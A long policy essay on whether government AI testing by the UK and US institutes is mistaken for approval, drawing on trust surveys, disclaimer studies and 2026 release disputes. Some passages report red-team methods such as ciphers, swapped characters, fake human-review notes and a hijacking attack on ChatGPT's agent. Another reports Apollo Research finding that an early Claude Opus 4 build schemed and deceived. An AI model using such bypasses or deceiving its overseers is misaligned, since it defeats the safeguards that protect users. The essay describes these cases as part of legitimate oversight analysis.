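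Most people may have no opinion for a test to change. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) asked 1,690 adults whom they trusted more to determine whether a model was safe, the US government or Anthropic. The government got 30% and Anthropic 14%, while 56% said they didn't know enough about the situation. The Minderoo Foundation's *Safe AI Campaign Research Report* (2026) found that only 9% of Australians had heard of their country's AI Safety Institute or national AI plan. After reading basic information about the two, most thought they could be effective. If Britons and Americans are similar, few know that these institutes exist, but those who hear of one may quite readily believe that it can be effective.

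### Labels on imaginary AI products

In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Scharowski, Benk and colleagues asked 302 Swiss adults, who matched the population in age and gender, to rate how far they would trust an AI system before and after learning that it had earned a certification label. In high-stakes cases, such as hiring or medical diagnosis, average trust rose from 49 to 58 on a 100-point scale. In low-stakes cases, such as music recommendations, it rose from 67 to 73. The same people gave both ratings, so some may have guessed what the researchers hoped to see.

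de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, avoided that problem by showing the label to some people and not to others. In their largest experiment, with 846 people chosen to represent the UK population, the label raised trust by roughly 0.8 to 1 point on a seven-point scale. It also made people more willing to use the system. In an earlier experiment with 232 volunteers, mostly in Germany, a label that listed seven principles of trustworthy AI raised trust more than a plain one did.

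Other researchers have found weaker effects. In an online study by Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (*In seal we trust?*, 2024), seals generally didn't change how much people trusted an AI system, except among participants who trusted the institution that issued the seal. If only about a third of Americans trust the federal government to govern AI, news that the US center has tested a model might increase trust in the model among that third but not among most of the others.

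A more basic limit of the label experiments is that they don't show how many people would mistake a government test for an approval. Participants in the British experiment read that a panel of experts had verified whether the system met set criteria, so those who trusted it more had understood the label correctly. The results suggest how much credibility a model would gain if people did mistake a test for an approval.

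Experience with a product seems to weaken the effect of a certificate. OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect* summarises a study in which 644 people used an AI system to identify bacterial infestations. Before they started, those who believed the system was certified trusted it more (3.53 against 3.19) and were slightly less vigilant. Afterwards, the system's performance mattered far more than the certificate, and a certified system that performed badly disappointed people more than an uncertified one. But customers don't get this kind of correction for the risks the institutes test, because using a model every day for a year to write emails doesn't show whether it would help a stranger break into a hospital's network.

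The experiments also offer evidence about how people judge untested models. Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, showed 100 people imaginary smart fridges and voice assistants with a traffic-light label for trustworthiness, or with no label. Participants rated unlabelled products about the same as those with the middle grade. In the British experiment, by contrast, seeing a labelled system made people trust an unlabelled one less. This may be because the British participants read explicitly that the second system had not received a label. Launch announcements don't mention tests that never happened, so most customers probably resemble Pfeuffer's participants and give an untested model the benefit of the doubt.

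### "Not evaluated by the Food and Drug Administration"

The dietary supplement disclaimer is the best-studied attempt by officials to stop people from inferring approval. American supplement makers don't need FDA approval to claim that a pill supports, say, heart health. According to Pharmacy Times' *FDA May Relax Dietary Supplement Warning Label Rules*, they must instead print a notice that the agency has not evaluated the claim and that the product is not meant to treat or prevent disease.

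Researchers at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston reviewed 11 studies of how shoppers respond to disclaimers on dietary supplements. According to Tufts Health & Nutrition Letter's *Supplement Disclaimers Make Little Impact*, consumers either missed the disclaimer or said it didn't change their view, and many still believed the FDA had evaluated the product after reading that it hadn't. In the largest survey, of 3,500 adults, 48.8% of supplement users and 45% of non-users wrongly agreed that a government agency must approve the effectiveness of herbal and weight-loss products before they go on sale. The trade magazine MM+M reports that many consumers dismissed the disclaimer as "a mandatory statement of liability protection". Readers could easily take the AI institutes' disclaimers about endorsement in the same way.

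*Exploring motivations, information behavior, perceptions, and intentions among dietary supplement users*, a German survey paper, describes an experiment in which the required disclaimer had no effect on how safe or effective people thought a supplement was, but a warning lowered both ratings. People seem to respond to negative information about a product and ignore statements about what an agency did or didn't do. By that reasoning, the UK institute did more to prevent a false impression of GPT-5.5 by reporting that testers had beaten its safeguards than it could have by saying, however often, that it doesn't endorse models.

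Assadourian, Peterson and Navar (2025), in *Label Statements and Perceived Health Benefits of Dietary Supplements*, tested small print in a randomised survey that showed each of 2,239 US adults one of several fish oil labels. Large trials have found that fish oil does not prevent heart attacks. The table gives the share of people who thought the product would probably reduce the risk of a heart attack.

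| Claim on the label | All participants | Those who did not take fish oil |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.9% | 43.3% |
| "Supports heart health" | 62.5% | 56.0% |
| "May reduce risk of coronary heart disease", with small print on the back that the research is not conclusive | 60.3% | 51.2% |

The claim raised belief despite its small print. Everyone who saw the third claim also saw its small print, so the experiment can't show whether the small print slightly weakened the effect. The labels made no significant difference among people who already took fish oil, which fits the finding that an official-looking mark matters most to people who don't know the product.

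The harshest review of disclaimers, Green and Armstrong's *Evidence on the Effects of Mandatory Disclaimers in Advertising* (2012), found 18 relevant experiments. It concluded that compulsory messages increased confusion in all of them and failed or did harm in the 15 that looked at attitudes or decisions. Both researchers openly oppose such rules, and they ran their own experiment, on dentists' advertisements, for a court case. They also argue that a message required by the government suggests to people that an authority has carefully reviewed the product, so a disclaimer could strengthen the belief it denies. This is more conjecture than finding, and it would apply more to a notice that governments forced AI developers to print than to the disclaimers that the institutes put in their own reports.

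People read too much into even a real approval. In a US trial of nearly 3,000 adults, published in 2011 by the physicians Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin, 39% thought the FDA approves only "extremely effective" drugs and 25% thought it approves only drugs without serious side effects. The trial is also the best reason to hope that disclaimers can work. Participants chose between a cholesterol drug that had only lowered cholesterol and one that had reduced heart attacks. A short explanation of the difference raised the share who chose the second drug from 59% to 71%. Participants saw that explanation next to the choice, and it covered what the evidence meant for them, whereas the institutes' fullest disclaimers are in technical reports published after launch.

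### A crime to claim approval

In 1933, American lawmakers considered implied endorsement dangerous enough to pass a criminal law against it. A company that wants to sell shares to the public must file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and can't sell until the statement takes effect. The SEC's staff may question the filing and ask for changes, but they check whether the company has disclosed what the law requires, not whether the shares are a good investment, so even a worthless company can register if it discloses its condition.

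Buyers could easily mistake registration with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) for government approval of the securities being sold. Section 23 of the Securities Act of 1933 therefore provides that registration is neither a finding that the filing is accurate nor an approval of the securities, and it makes it unlawful to tell a prospective buyer otherwise. SEC rules also require a notice on the cover of the prospectus, the document that offers the securities. The notice must state that the SEC has not approved or disapproved the securities or judged whether the prospectus is accurate and adequate, and that any claim to the contrary is a criminal offence. Under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, advisers may truthfully mention that they are registered but may not suggest that the government has recommended or approved them.

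Like "registered with the SEC", "tested by the US center" can be true and still lead a buyer to a false conclusion. An investor has somewhat better grounds for that conclusion, because registration is compulsory and the SEC can suspend a misleading filing. The AI test is voluntary, and no notice has to accompany the announcement. The securities rule reflects what lawmakers feared, though, and doesn't measure what investors believed. The supplement research suggests that investors may not read the notice either.

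### Who could infer what

A member of the public could conclude from a test that a model is safe to use, even for things the institutes didn't examine. For example, Janet Vestal Kelly hoped that vetting would protect children. The polls, label experiments and supplement studies all concern the public.

Business buyers are more likely to conclude that a supplier has been through due diligence, but there is almost no direct evidence about them. Most of the label experiments recruited ordinary people, and PYMNTS's statement that banks might treat federal tests as a seal was a prediction. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026), which argues for independent certification of AI, concedes that certification may not change behaviour if buyers don't care enough about it. A firm choosing a model to summarise contracts may care about price and accuracy and give little thought to bioweapons, in which case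 a test would neither mislead nor persuade it.

Investors in an AI company might infer from government testing that the government is unlikely to obstruct the company's products. The inference could be sound even if the tests reveal nothing about safety, because taking part shows some cooperation with officials. The nearest research concerns a different kind of investor, the customer of an automated financial adviser. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) reports that in earlier work on trust signals, seals on shopping websites raised trust but some AI labels had no effect.

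Most legislators on record have not concluded that voluntary testing makes a law unnecessary. Khanna asked why the center's reports had stopped, and 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its promise on testing. But people who write such letters already follow the subject closely, and colleagues whom a headline might reassure have no reason to write.

Foreign governments probably vary most in how they read official tests. One without its own testers might rely on a British or American result. Liz Kendall said other countries had taken an interest in the UK institute after its work on Mythos Preview. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that people in Southeast Asia have the most trust in their own governments to regulate AI, while North Americans and Europeans are more sceptical. If seals work mainly on people who trust the issuer, the same announcement could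 carry more weight in some countries than in others. Officials who read Howard Lutnick's remarks about American AI dominance may also have discounted the American center's findings as salesmanship.

### How far the evidence carries over

One could reasonably object that none of this applies to AI, because people buy supplements in a hurry, while the customers who spend most on AI employ security specialists who read system cards and know that a test of hacking ability is not a licence. These specialists are probably harder to mislead.

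But a system card can't correct an impression if it leaves out the relevant facts. The o1 card disclosed the government tests but not their results, so until the institutes reported them thirteen days later, in December 2024, even the most careful reader could conclude only that the tests had taken place. In the earlier example, such a reader should stay near 90.5%, and a specialist might well do so. But many customers, such as schools and small clinics, have no specialist and are in much the same position as someone buying fish oil.

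Experts may also use a label they don't believe in. An employee who chooses a tested model can record the test as a justification to show a manager or an auditor if something goes wrong. The official test then helps the developer make a sale without deceiving the employee. None of the experiments would detect this, because they measure what people believe about a product, not what people expect others to accept.

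Supplements also differ from AI models because Americans know the FDA as a body that approves things, while few people know what either AI institute does. People may therefore be less inclined to assume that an institute has approved anything. But the supplement notice is on the bottle, while a customer who hears about a model from an advertisement or a news story will usually see no disclaimer, which makes a false impression harder to correct. Nobody yet knows which difference matters more.

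An experiment to find out would be cheap. Assadourian and colleagues calculated that 388 people per label would give them an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference. At that group size, about 1,550 people would be enough to compare four versions of a launch announcement: one that doesn't mention a test, one that does, one that also includes the institute's disclaimer, and one that claims official approval. If people who read "tested" answered like those who read "approved", that would support the premise that the public treats testing as approval. The third group's answers would show whether the disclaimer helps.

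## Whether the institutes can delay, change or stop a release

The credibility a launch gains from a government test is partly deserved if a bad result would have changed something. The third premise of the charge is that a bad result would neither have stopped the launch nor changed what the public heard.

Neither institute has a legal veto over a release. Officials can still influence one by putting informal pressure on the company, showing it a fault that it may then fix, or publishing something embarrassing. They can also let the company worry that they will publish. Outsiders often can't see whether officials have done any of these things.

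### No veto in either country

No act of Parliament gives the UK institute a say over releases. In September 2026, a parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill, after the government had put off its plans for an AI law once. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has since indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026). He wants to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact", which would cover independent checks on AI among other things. An agreement on principles would not let the institute stop a release, and a British law that did is probably a long way off.

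The American center has no veto either, and the June 2026 order rules out using its testing provisions as a basis for licensing. But the center is part of the Commerce Department, which also runs export controls and used them to force a model off the market ten days after President Trump signed the order.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners who defend computer systems. On 12 June the company received an order to cut off access to the models for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

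The order was a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, which Reuters saw a few days later. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), which carried the Reuters story, reports that Lutnick feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models. He relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets his department control emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used that power. Others doubted that it applied, because foreign customers use a model remotely and the regulations don't cover remote access. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* points out that the department often sends private letters restricting semiconductor sales, but that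 none had been as broad as this one.

Neither institute's findings seem to have prompted the order. Anthropic writes in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that officials had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and had the model identify software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. The US government had helped test the same safeguards before launch. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) lists it and the UK institute among the testers who spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the launch. If so, the order reversed that approval after three days.

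People disagree about how serious Amazon's discovery was. Anthropic found that every model it tried, including the small, much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an exploit, which would mean the government recalled a product over something customers could get elsewhere. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* instead reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that opened up the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model, which would mean the testers had missed a serious hole before launch. Politics may have mattered too. The administration had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and Just Security noted speculation that officials were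 targeting it.

The department restored access to Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers on 26 June and lifted the controls entirely on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that, by its own figures, blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic wrote that the center's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong".

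That is very warm praise from an institute that doesn't endorse products, and the public learned of it from the company that makes the product. It is also hard to reconcile with the order, because if the old safeguards were already extraordinarily strong, the center's tests gave little reason to withdraw the model. The tests may have helped end the restrictions, but they can't explain why the restrictions began.

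Other publications then made the praise stronger. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* presents Anthropic's summary as the researchers' own words, saying that the center's researchers described the safeguards as "extraordinarily strong". Techopedia wrote that the center had verified the 99% figure, although Anthropic had not said so. Someone who read only Techopedia's version would think that a government laboratory had certified a specific number. This is a documented case of the first premise, in which the limits of a test are lost as publications repeat the news. Officials had reportedly told the center to pause its public reports that month, so readers had no official account to compare with the coverage.

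### GPT-5.6 and the "green light"

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month when the White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices asked it to limit the launch. Axios called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release. A source told Axios that the model's abilities were "Mythos-like" and that Lutnick wanted to be sure all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it. According to Tom's Hardware, Lutnick called OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to warn him against releasing the model publicly without approval.

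| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signs the order on voluntary testing |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department restricts both; Anthropic switches them off |
| 26 June | Mythos 5 returns for a few organisations; OpenAI starts a limited preview of GPT-5.6 |
| 30 June | The department lifts its controls on Anthropic's models |
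| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public |
| 17 July | CNBC reports that the administration is deciding who gets new frontier models |

None of these accounts mentions a law that entitled officials to insist. Officials may not have needed one, because the department had demonstrated its power over a competitor two weeks earlier.

About 20 companies had access when the preview began. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) says the government had approved their participation. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) instead describes partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which could mean only that OpenAI sent officials a list. But the company also wrote that it was limiting the launch at the government's request and didn't want this kind of process to become the long-term default.

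The center then tested the model, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July OpenAI announced a full release for that Thursday. Altman told CNBC that the company had made "many changes" during its talks with officials, but didn't say what they were (Smillie 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*). OpenAI said it had received a green light. A White House official denied this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies" (Axios 2026, *Scoop*).

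The denial is legally correct but hard to believe as a description of what happened in June 2026. OpenAI had told its customers in writing that it was holding back the model because officials had asked it to. The sources who described warnings and approvals are anonymous and may have exaggerated, but OpenAI's post and Altman's remarks are on the record and are enough to show that the government influenced when the public got the model.

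The center's tests seem to have mattered more here than they did with Fable 5. OpenAI said the government supported a wide launch unless the extra testing raised concerns, so a bad enough result might have prolonged the preview. No other release on the public record came as close to depending on an institute's test. The tests can't have caused the delay, though, because officials requested it before the extra testing began. The public still doesn't know what the center found, or whether any of the "many changes" responded to it.

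A week after the release, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cited two people familiar with the matter as saying that officials had begun choosing which companies could use the newest models. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made that choice themselves, through programmes that gave selected defenders their best hacking models. The White House had just launched a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle to help the government and companies find and fix software flaws, and one source said Gold Eagle would also put officials in charge of access. A White House official again replied that any testing was voluntary and that companies decided on releases.

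On 3 August five members of the U.S. Senate (2026), all Democrats, wrote to Lutnick and other officials to ask what standards and legal powers governed these interventions. They also asked on what authority officials had pressed companies to modify their models, "formally or informally", including when the implied alternative was an export control. The senators did not oppose intervention, but they wanted Congress to write the rules. They worried that customers would turn to Chinese models if American ones could become unavailable without notice.

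OpenAI also released its next major model gradually, as Ruberry (2026) reported that September in *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*. A company may have its own reasons for a phased launch, so customers can't tell from the phasing alone whether officials asked for it.

### When officials could have said no

Until June 2026, anyone who took "tested by the government" to mean "approved by the government" was wrong. After GPT-5.6, the mistake is much more understandable. Holmberg (2026), in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, told readers of the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle that the White House had "cleared the launch following technical testing", which most of them would have taken to mean that the model had passed.

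The impression of endorsement is also useful to the developer. The Next Web's *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* argued that the arrangement gave OpenAI "a measure of political cover", because people would find it harder to blame the company for a model released with the government's explicit involvement. OpenAI probably wasn't seeking that cover, since it came with a two-week delay that the company didn't want.

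Whether such a release deserves more trust depends on whether officials hold back the right models. In the invented batch of a thousand, 855 acceptable and 90 unacceptable models carried the "tested" label. Suppose officials now hold back half of the unacceptable ones and, by mistake, 2% of the acceptable ones. The chance that a tested model on the market is acceptable becomes

838 / (838 + 45) ≈ 0.949,

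up from 90.5%. A buyer would be right to take some comfort from the release, though less than from a real approval, which was worth 97.7%. Now suppose officials hold back one model in ten for reasons unrelated to safety, such as a quarrel with the developer. The figure stays at 90.5%, and the release tells the buyer nothing new.

The two cases of June 2026 don't show which of these is closer to the truth. Officials withdrew Fable 5 over a weakness whose importance is in dispute, and they delayed GPT-5.6 because of how capable it was, before the center had finished testing. No public standard links a test result to a decision. Anthropic complained that governments have no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak. It is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, and proposes to score each jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack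 it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find.

Anthropic would obviously benefit from a scale that gave Amazon's discovery a low score. But if a scale of this kind were in public use, customers could at least ask what score had led officials to withdraw one model and allow another. For now, informal pressure has made it more natural to infer that officials approve of the models that are released, without giving customers much more reason to believe it.

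### Faults that developers fixed

There is better evidence that the institutes influence releases through their findings than that they can stop a release. In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of their work with the two institutes.

According to OpenAI, the two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT's agent, which operates a computer on the user's behalf, could have let an attacker control that computer for the length of a session and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI's engineers at first thought other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. The center's testers then combined the flaws with a hijacking attack, in which planted instructions take over the AI itself, and the combination worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of the report. The center had seen the product before launch but attacked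 the released version, so customers were already using the agent.

The UK institute worked on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse and sent the company more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. Some led to engineering fixes, and others to changes in how OpenAI enforced its policies or trained its filters.

Anthropic let the institutes attack successive versions of the filters that guard Claude against dangerous requests. Testers got past them with ciphers, swapped characters, and notes falsely claiming that a person had already reviewed the material. One way of encoding harmful conversations worked so broadly that Anthropic redesigned the system rather than just blocking that method.

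| Product | Testers | What the developer changed | When | Who attests to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's agent | US center | Closed two security holes | After launch | OpenAI |
| ChatGPT's agent and GPT-5 | UK institute | Repaired and retrained safeguards against biological misuse | Partly before launch | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Both | Redesigned its filters | Partly before launch | Anthropic |
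| GPT-5.5 | UK institute | Updated its safeguards against hacking | Around launch | UK institute, which could not confirm that the final version worked |

Except for GPT-5.5, the evidence comes from companies describing their own diligence, and reporting a repaired fault makes a company look careful. The accounts still deserve some weight because they are specific, the institutes know what they found and could object to a false account, and OpenAI volunteered that its own engineers had underestimated the problem.

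All four changes were to safeguards or ordinary security. A developer can fix a security flaw in a day or retrain a filter in a week or two, as Anthropic did for Fable 5, but it can't easily remove a model's ability to hack without making the model worse at programming. When testers find that a model is dangerously capable, the practical response is to limit who can use it. The institutes' influence on such release decisions is much harder to find.

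### Looking for a cancelled launch

No developer appears to have said publicly that it delayed or cancelled a release because of something either institute found. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview on its own judgement, and the UK institute's results supported a decision the company had already made. In November 2026 Anthropic also announced that it would delay the release of a frontier model by six weeks to improve safety and security. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, might extend the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay.

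The lack of a known case is only weak evidence that no company has shelved a model after a bad test. A company that did so would have little reason to announce it, and the center's confidentiality terms might stop officials from disclosing it. The center has tested models that stayed unreleased, and the reasons are not publicly known.

A private tester has come closer than the institutes to a documented recommendation against release. Apollo Research, a London group that studies deception by AI systems, examined an early build of Claude Opus 4 before Anthropic released the model in May 2025. Apollo found that the build schemed and deceived so often that it advised Anthropic not to deploy it, internally or externally. Anthropic published this advice in the model's system card. It attributed most of the behaviour to a fault that made the early build too willing to follow harmful instructions.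 Anthropic said it had since largely corrected the fault, and it released a later build.

Apollo had no more legal power than the institutes, yet it gave the kind of verdict they refuse to give, and the public could read it on launch day. Publishing it did Anthropic fairly little harm, since the company could add that it had dealt with the problem. Apollo's published advice concerned only the early build, so readers had to rely on Anthropic's claim that the released one was better. Even so, customers learned more from that passage than from the o1 system card's mention of government testers.

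### The threat of publicity

A developer might hold back a weak model if it expected officials to say so. The UK institute has published unflattering findings about American models by name, so developers have reason to expect this. But the threat hasn't stopped a launch. Anthropic released the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024 after both institutes had got past its safeguards, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 although the British testers hadn't been able to check its final fixes. Neither company seems to have suffered much for it, because customers were already used to the idea that people can jailbreak any model.

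The threat of publication may work better at speeding up repairs. A developer that knows an institute will publicly describe a flaw has good reason to fix it first, so that it can say so when the description appears. The American center's testers had little of this leverage even before the reported halt to its publications.

### How far influence answers the third premise

The premise is too strong because it leaves out repairs. If a bad test result leads a developer to fix its safeguards, customers get a better product, even though the launch goes ahead and the result may never become public. In the earlier worked example, such repairs justified some of the buyer's extra confidence. The accounts from September 2025 show that such repairs happen, but not how often they make an unacceptable model acceptable.

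There is no public example of an institute's finding stopping a launch, and there are two of launches going ahead after testers had beaten the safeguards. The exception is in the United States, where for a few weeks in 2026 the White House probably would have held back GPT-5.6 if the center had found something alarming. But that power belonged to the White House and the Commerce Secretary, who could also block a release when the center had found nothing, or ignore the center altogether.

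American officials still leave most public disclosure to the developer. Someone who started using GPT-5.6 on 9 July 2026 could have known that officials had delayed it, that a government laboratory had tested it and that OpenAI had changed it as a result of the talks, but could not have known what had been wrong with it.

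## What the renamings and new mandates changed

Most people who heard that officials had tested GPT-5.6 learned little about the test except who ran it. By then, neither the American center nor its British counterpart still had the word "safety" in its name. Removing the word might lead people to infer less from a test, but that depends on whether they notice the change and whether the testers have stopped examining anything customers care about.

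### Britain: from "Safety" to "Security"

Peter Kyle, then the Technology Secretary, announced the British renaming at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The UK government's press release that day, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, ties the new name to a focus on weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would run a new criminal misuse team with the Home Office and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

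Kyle said in the same release that the institute's work "won't change". Ten days later he told Parliament that the new name better reflected priorities the team had "always focused on" (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

That is hard to reconcile with what ministers said when they set up the institute. The UK government's founding paper of 2023 listed four priorities for early tests. One was societal impacts, which covered biased outputs, systemic discrimination, privacy harms, psychological effects and damage to democracy. At the launch, the government promised to explore "all the risks, from social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI. Free speech was not among the four priorities, so the institute lost no stated work on it, but bias had been part of its job.

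Kyle's claim is more accurate as a description of the tests the institute published. The joint reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 came out before the renaming, and neither included a test for bias.

Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science committee, that his department would deal with bias through schemes outside the institute, such as the Fairness Innovation Challenge. He had told the institute to test models "wherever they come from, open or closed". He added that the government could not ignore risks from the models themselves, rather than from people misusing them, so the institute remained interested in loss of control.

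Some press reports overstated the change. Fortune (2025) reported that the institute would also stop focusing on AI-fuelled disinformation, but the press release doesn't mention disinformation. Some societal research also continued. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute published a paper on sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear.

The arrangement in Kyle's letter lasted about seventeen months. In July 2026 the government broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, which supports the Prime Minister. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* assigns work on disinformation to the culture department but does not mention the bias schemes.

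### America: from "Safety" to "Standards and Innovation"

The American institute began with broader aims. The US Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*, published around the time of the 2024 Seoul summit, gives it three goals: to advance the science of AI safety, to spread good safety practices, and to support the institutions working on them. The institute would test models for "potential and emerging risks" and help build an international network of similar bodies.

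In March 2025, before the institute was renamed, WIRED reported on new instructions to the outside scientists who worked with it. According to EMEA Tribune's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*, a copy of that report, NIST removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them. It also dropped work on labelling AI-generated content and asked the scientists to prioritise "reducing ideological bias". Britain had told its institute not to focus on bias, whereas the American government kept the word but used it in a different sense.

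Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the new name on 3 June 2025. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) makes the center "industry's primary point of contact" in the government for testing and joint research, and lists six tasks. One task continues the institute's work of making voluntary agreements with developers and testing models for national security risks. The statement now limits this work to "demonstrable" risks, and its examples include hacking, biological threats and chemical weapons but not loss of control.

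The rest of the list was mostly new. The center would study rival countries' AI systems for hidden weaknesses and foreign influence, and track international competition in AI. It would also represent American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments. In 2024 the department had described the institute's scientists as working with civil society, academia, industry and the public sector, but civil society doesn't appear in the 2025 list.

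Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and said innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". In the next sentence he promised that commercial systems would remain secure "to our national security standards". Carvao (2025) called this language somewhat contradictory, which understates the conflict.

People who followed the institute disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie quoted Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, who welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". A month later, Carvao described a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability and towards innovation, speed and competition. Carson was right that the testing continued, since the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI survived and the center still measured hacking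 ability, but the center was now supposed to serve different interests, as Carvao said.

### America again: from "AI" to "Super Intelligence"

The latest renaming began at a White House lunch on 29 September 2026, when Trump told technology executives that the government was "officially renaming" artificial intelligence because "artificial" did not describe it properly. "It's superior intelligence," he said, according to IANS's *Trump plans to rename AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). By 12 October, Reuters was using the center's new name.

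The mandate hardly changed. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* lists the same six tasks as the 2025 statement, with "SI" in place of "AI". The only other notable difference is that two references to the agency's Information Technology Laboratory now read "NIST staff". The list still mentions only "unclassified" evaluations, although the May 2026 agreements allow classified ones, so it doesn't fully describe what the center does.

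| Change | Dropped | Kept | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute, 14 February 2025 | Bias and discrimination as a focus | Tests for weapons, hacking, weak safeguards and loss of control | A criminal misuse team |
| US center, 3 June 2025 | Safety as the stated goal; the role in building a network of safety institutes | Voluntary agreements; tests for national-security risks; its place in NIST | Serving as industry's point of contact; assessing foreign AI; opposing foreign regulation |
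| US center, by 12 October 2026 | Nothing of substance | All six tasks | Nothing of substance |

The new words still affect how a test sounds. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for a system that outdoes people at nearly everything. Terrill (2026) reported in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* that some experts found the term more aspirational than accurate. Lawler (2026) described the label in *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding* as part of an effort by the president and technology executives to change how people talk about AI. Testing at a center for super intelligence makes a developer's model sound powerful, whatever the testers find. This benefits most developers because they are selling power, though it has nothing to do with whether the model is safe.

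### Whether a narrower name misleads less

On one view, the British change should have reduced implied endorsement. "Secure against misuse" is a narrower claim than "safe", because a model that no criminal can exploit may still treat people unfairly or give them dangerous medical advice. Customers who infer approval from a security institute's test should therefore infer a narrower approval.

The opposite view is that customers never pay attention to the name and still hear "tested by the government," even though the government now examines fewer of the things that could hurt them.

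Bias in hiring is now outside the British mandate and doesn't appear in the American one. If a company buys a model to sort job applications and the model marks down women, neither institute's tests are likely to have revealed this. In the invented example used so far, a buyer who was 90% confident that a model was acceptable should have become 90.5% confident on hearing that officials had tested it. For bias, the buyer's confidence should stay at 90%, because biased models are as likely as fair ones to be labeled as tested. A buyer who mistook the test for an approval would still become 97.7% confident, nearly eight points too high.

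Both institutes do test for hacking, so the same mistake is smaller there. If developers fix a third of the unacceptable models after hearing from the testers, the buyer can be 93.7% confident that a model is acceptable, and the error shrinks to four percentage points. Narrower tests therefore leave more harms for which a careless reader makes the full error.

The new name can help only if the recruiter notices it and works out what it excludes. OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), an entry by one of the organisation's own policy analysts, presents the renaming as reflecting "a broader mandate encompassing both safety and security risks". The mandate actually narrowed, because the founding paper had already put both safety and security in scope and the renaming took bias out. A recruiter is unlikely to notice that limit if a policy analyst can read the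 new name as an expansion.

American readers have had even less help in noticing the change. In October 2026, sixteen months after Lutnick removed "safety" from the center's name, Reuters described it as a unit that evaluates models "for safety and capabilities". In November, ABC News carried an Associated Press story with "the US center for AI safety" in its headline. Britain's AI Security Institute has encouraged the association with safety by saying on its website that its work with companies improves their systems' "safety and security".

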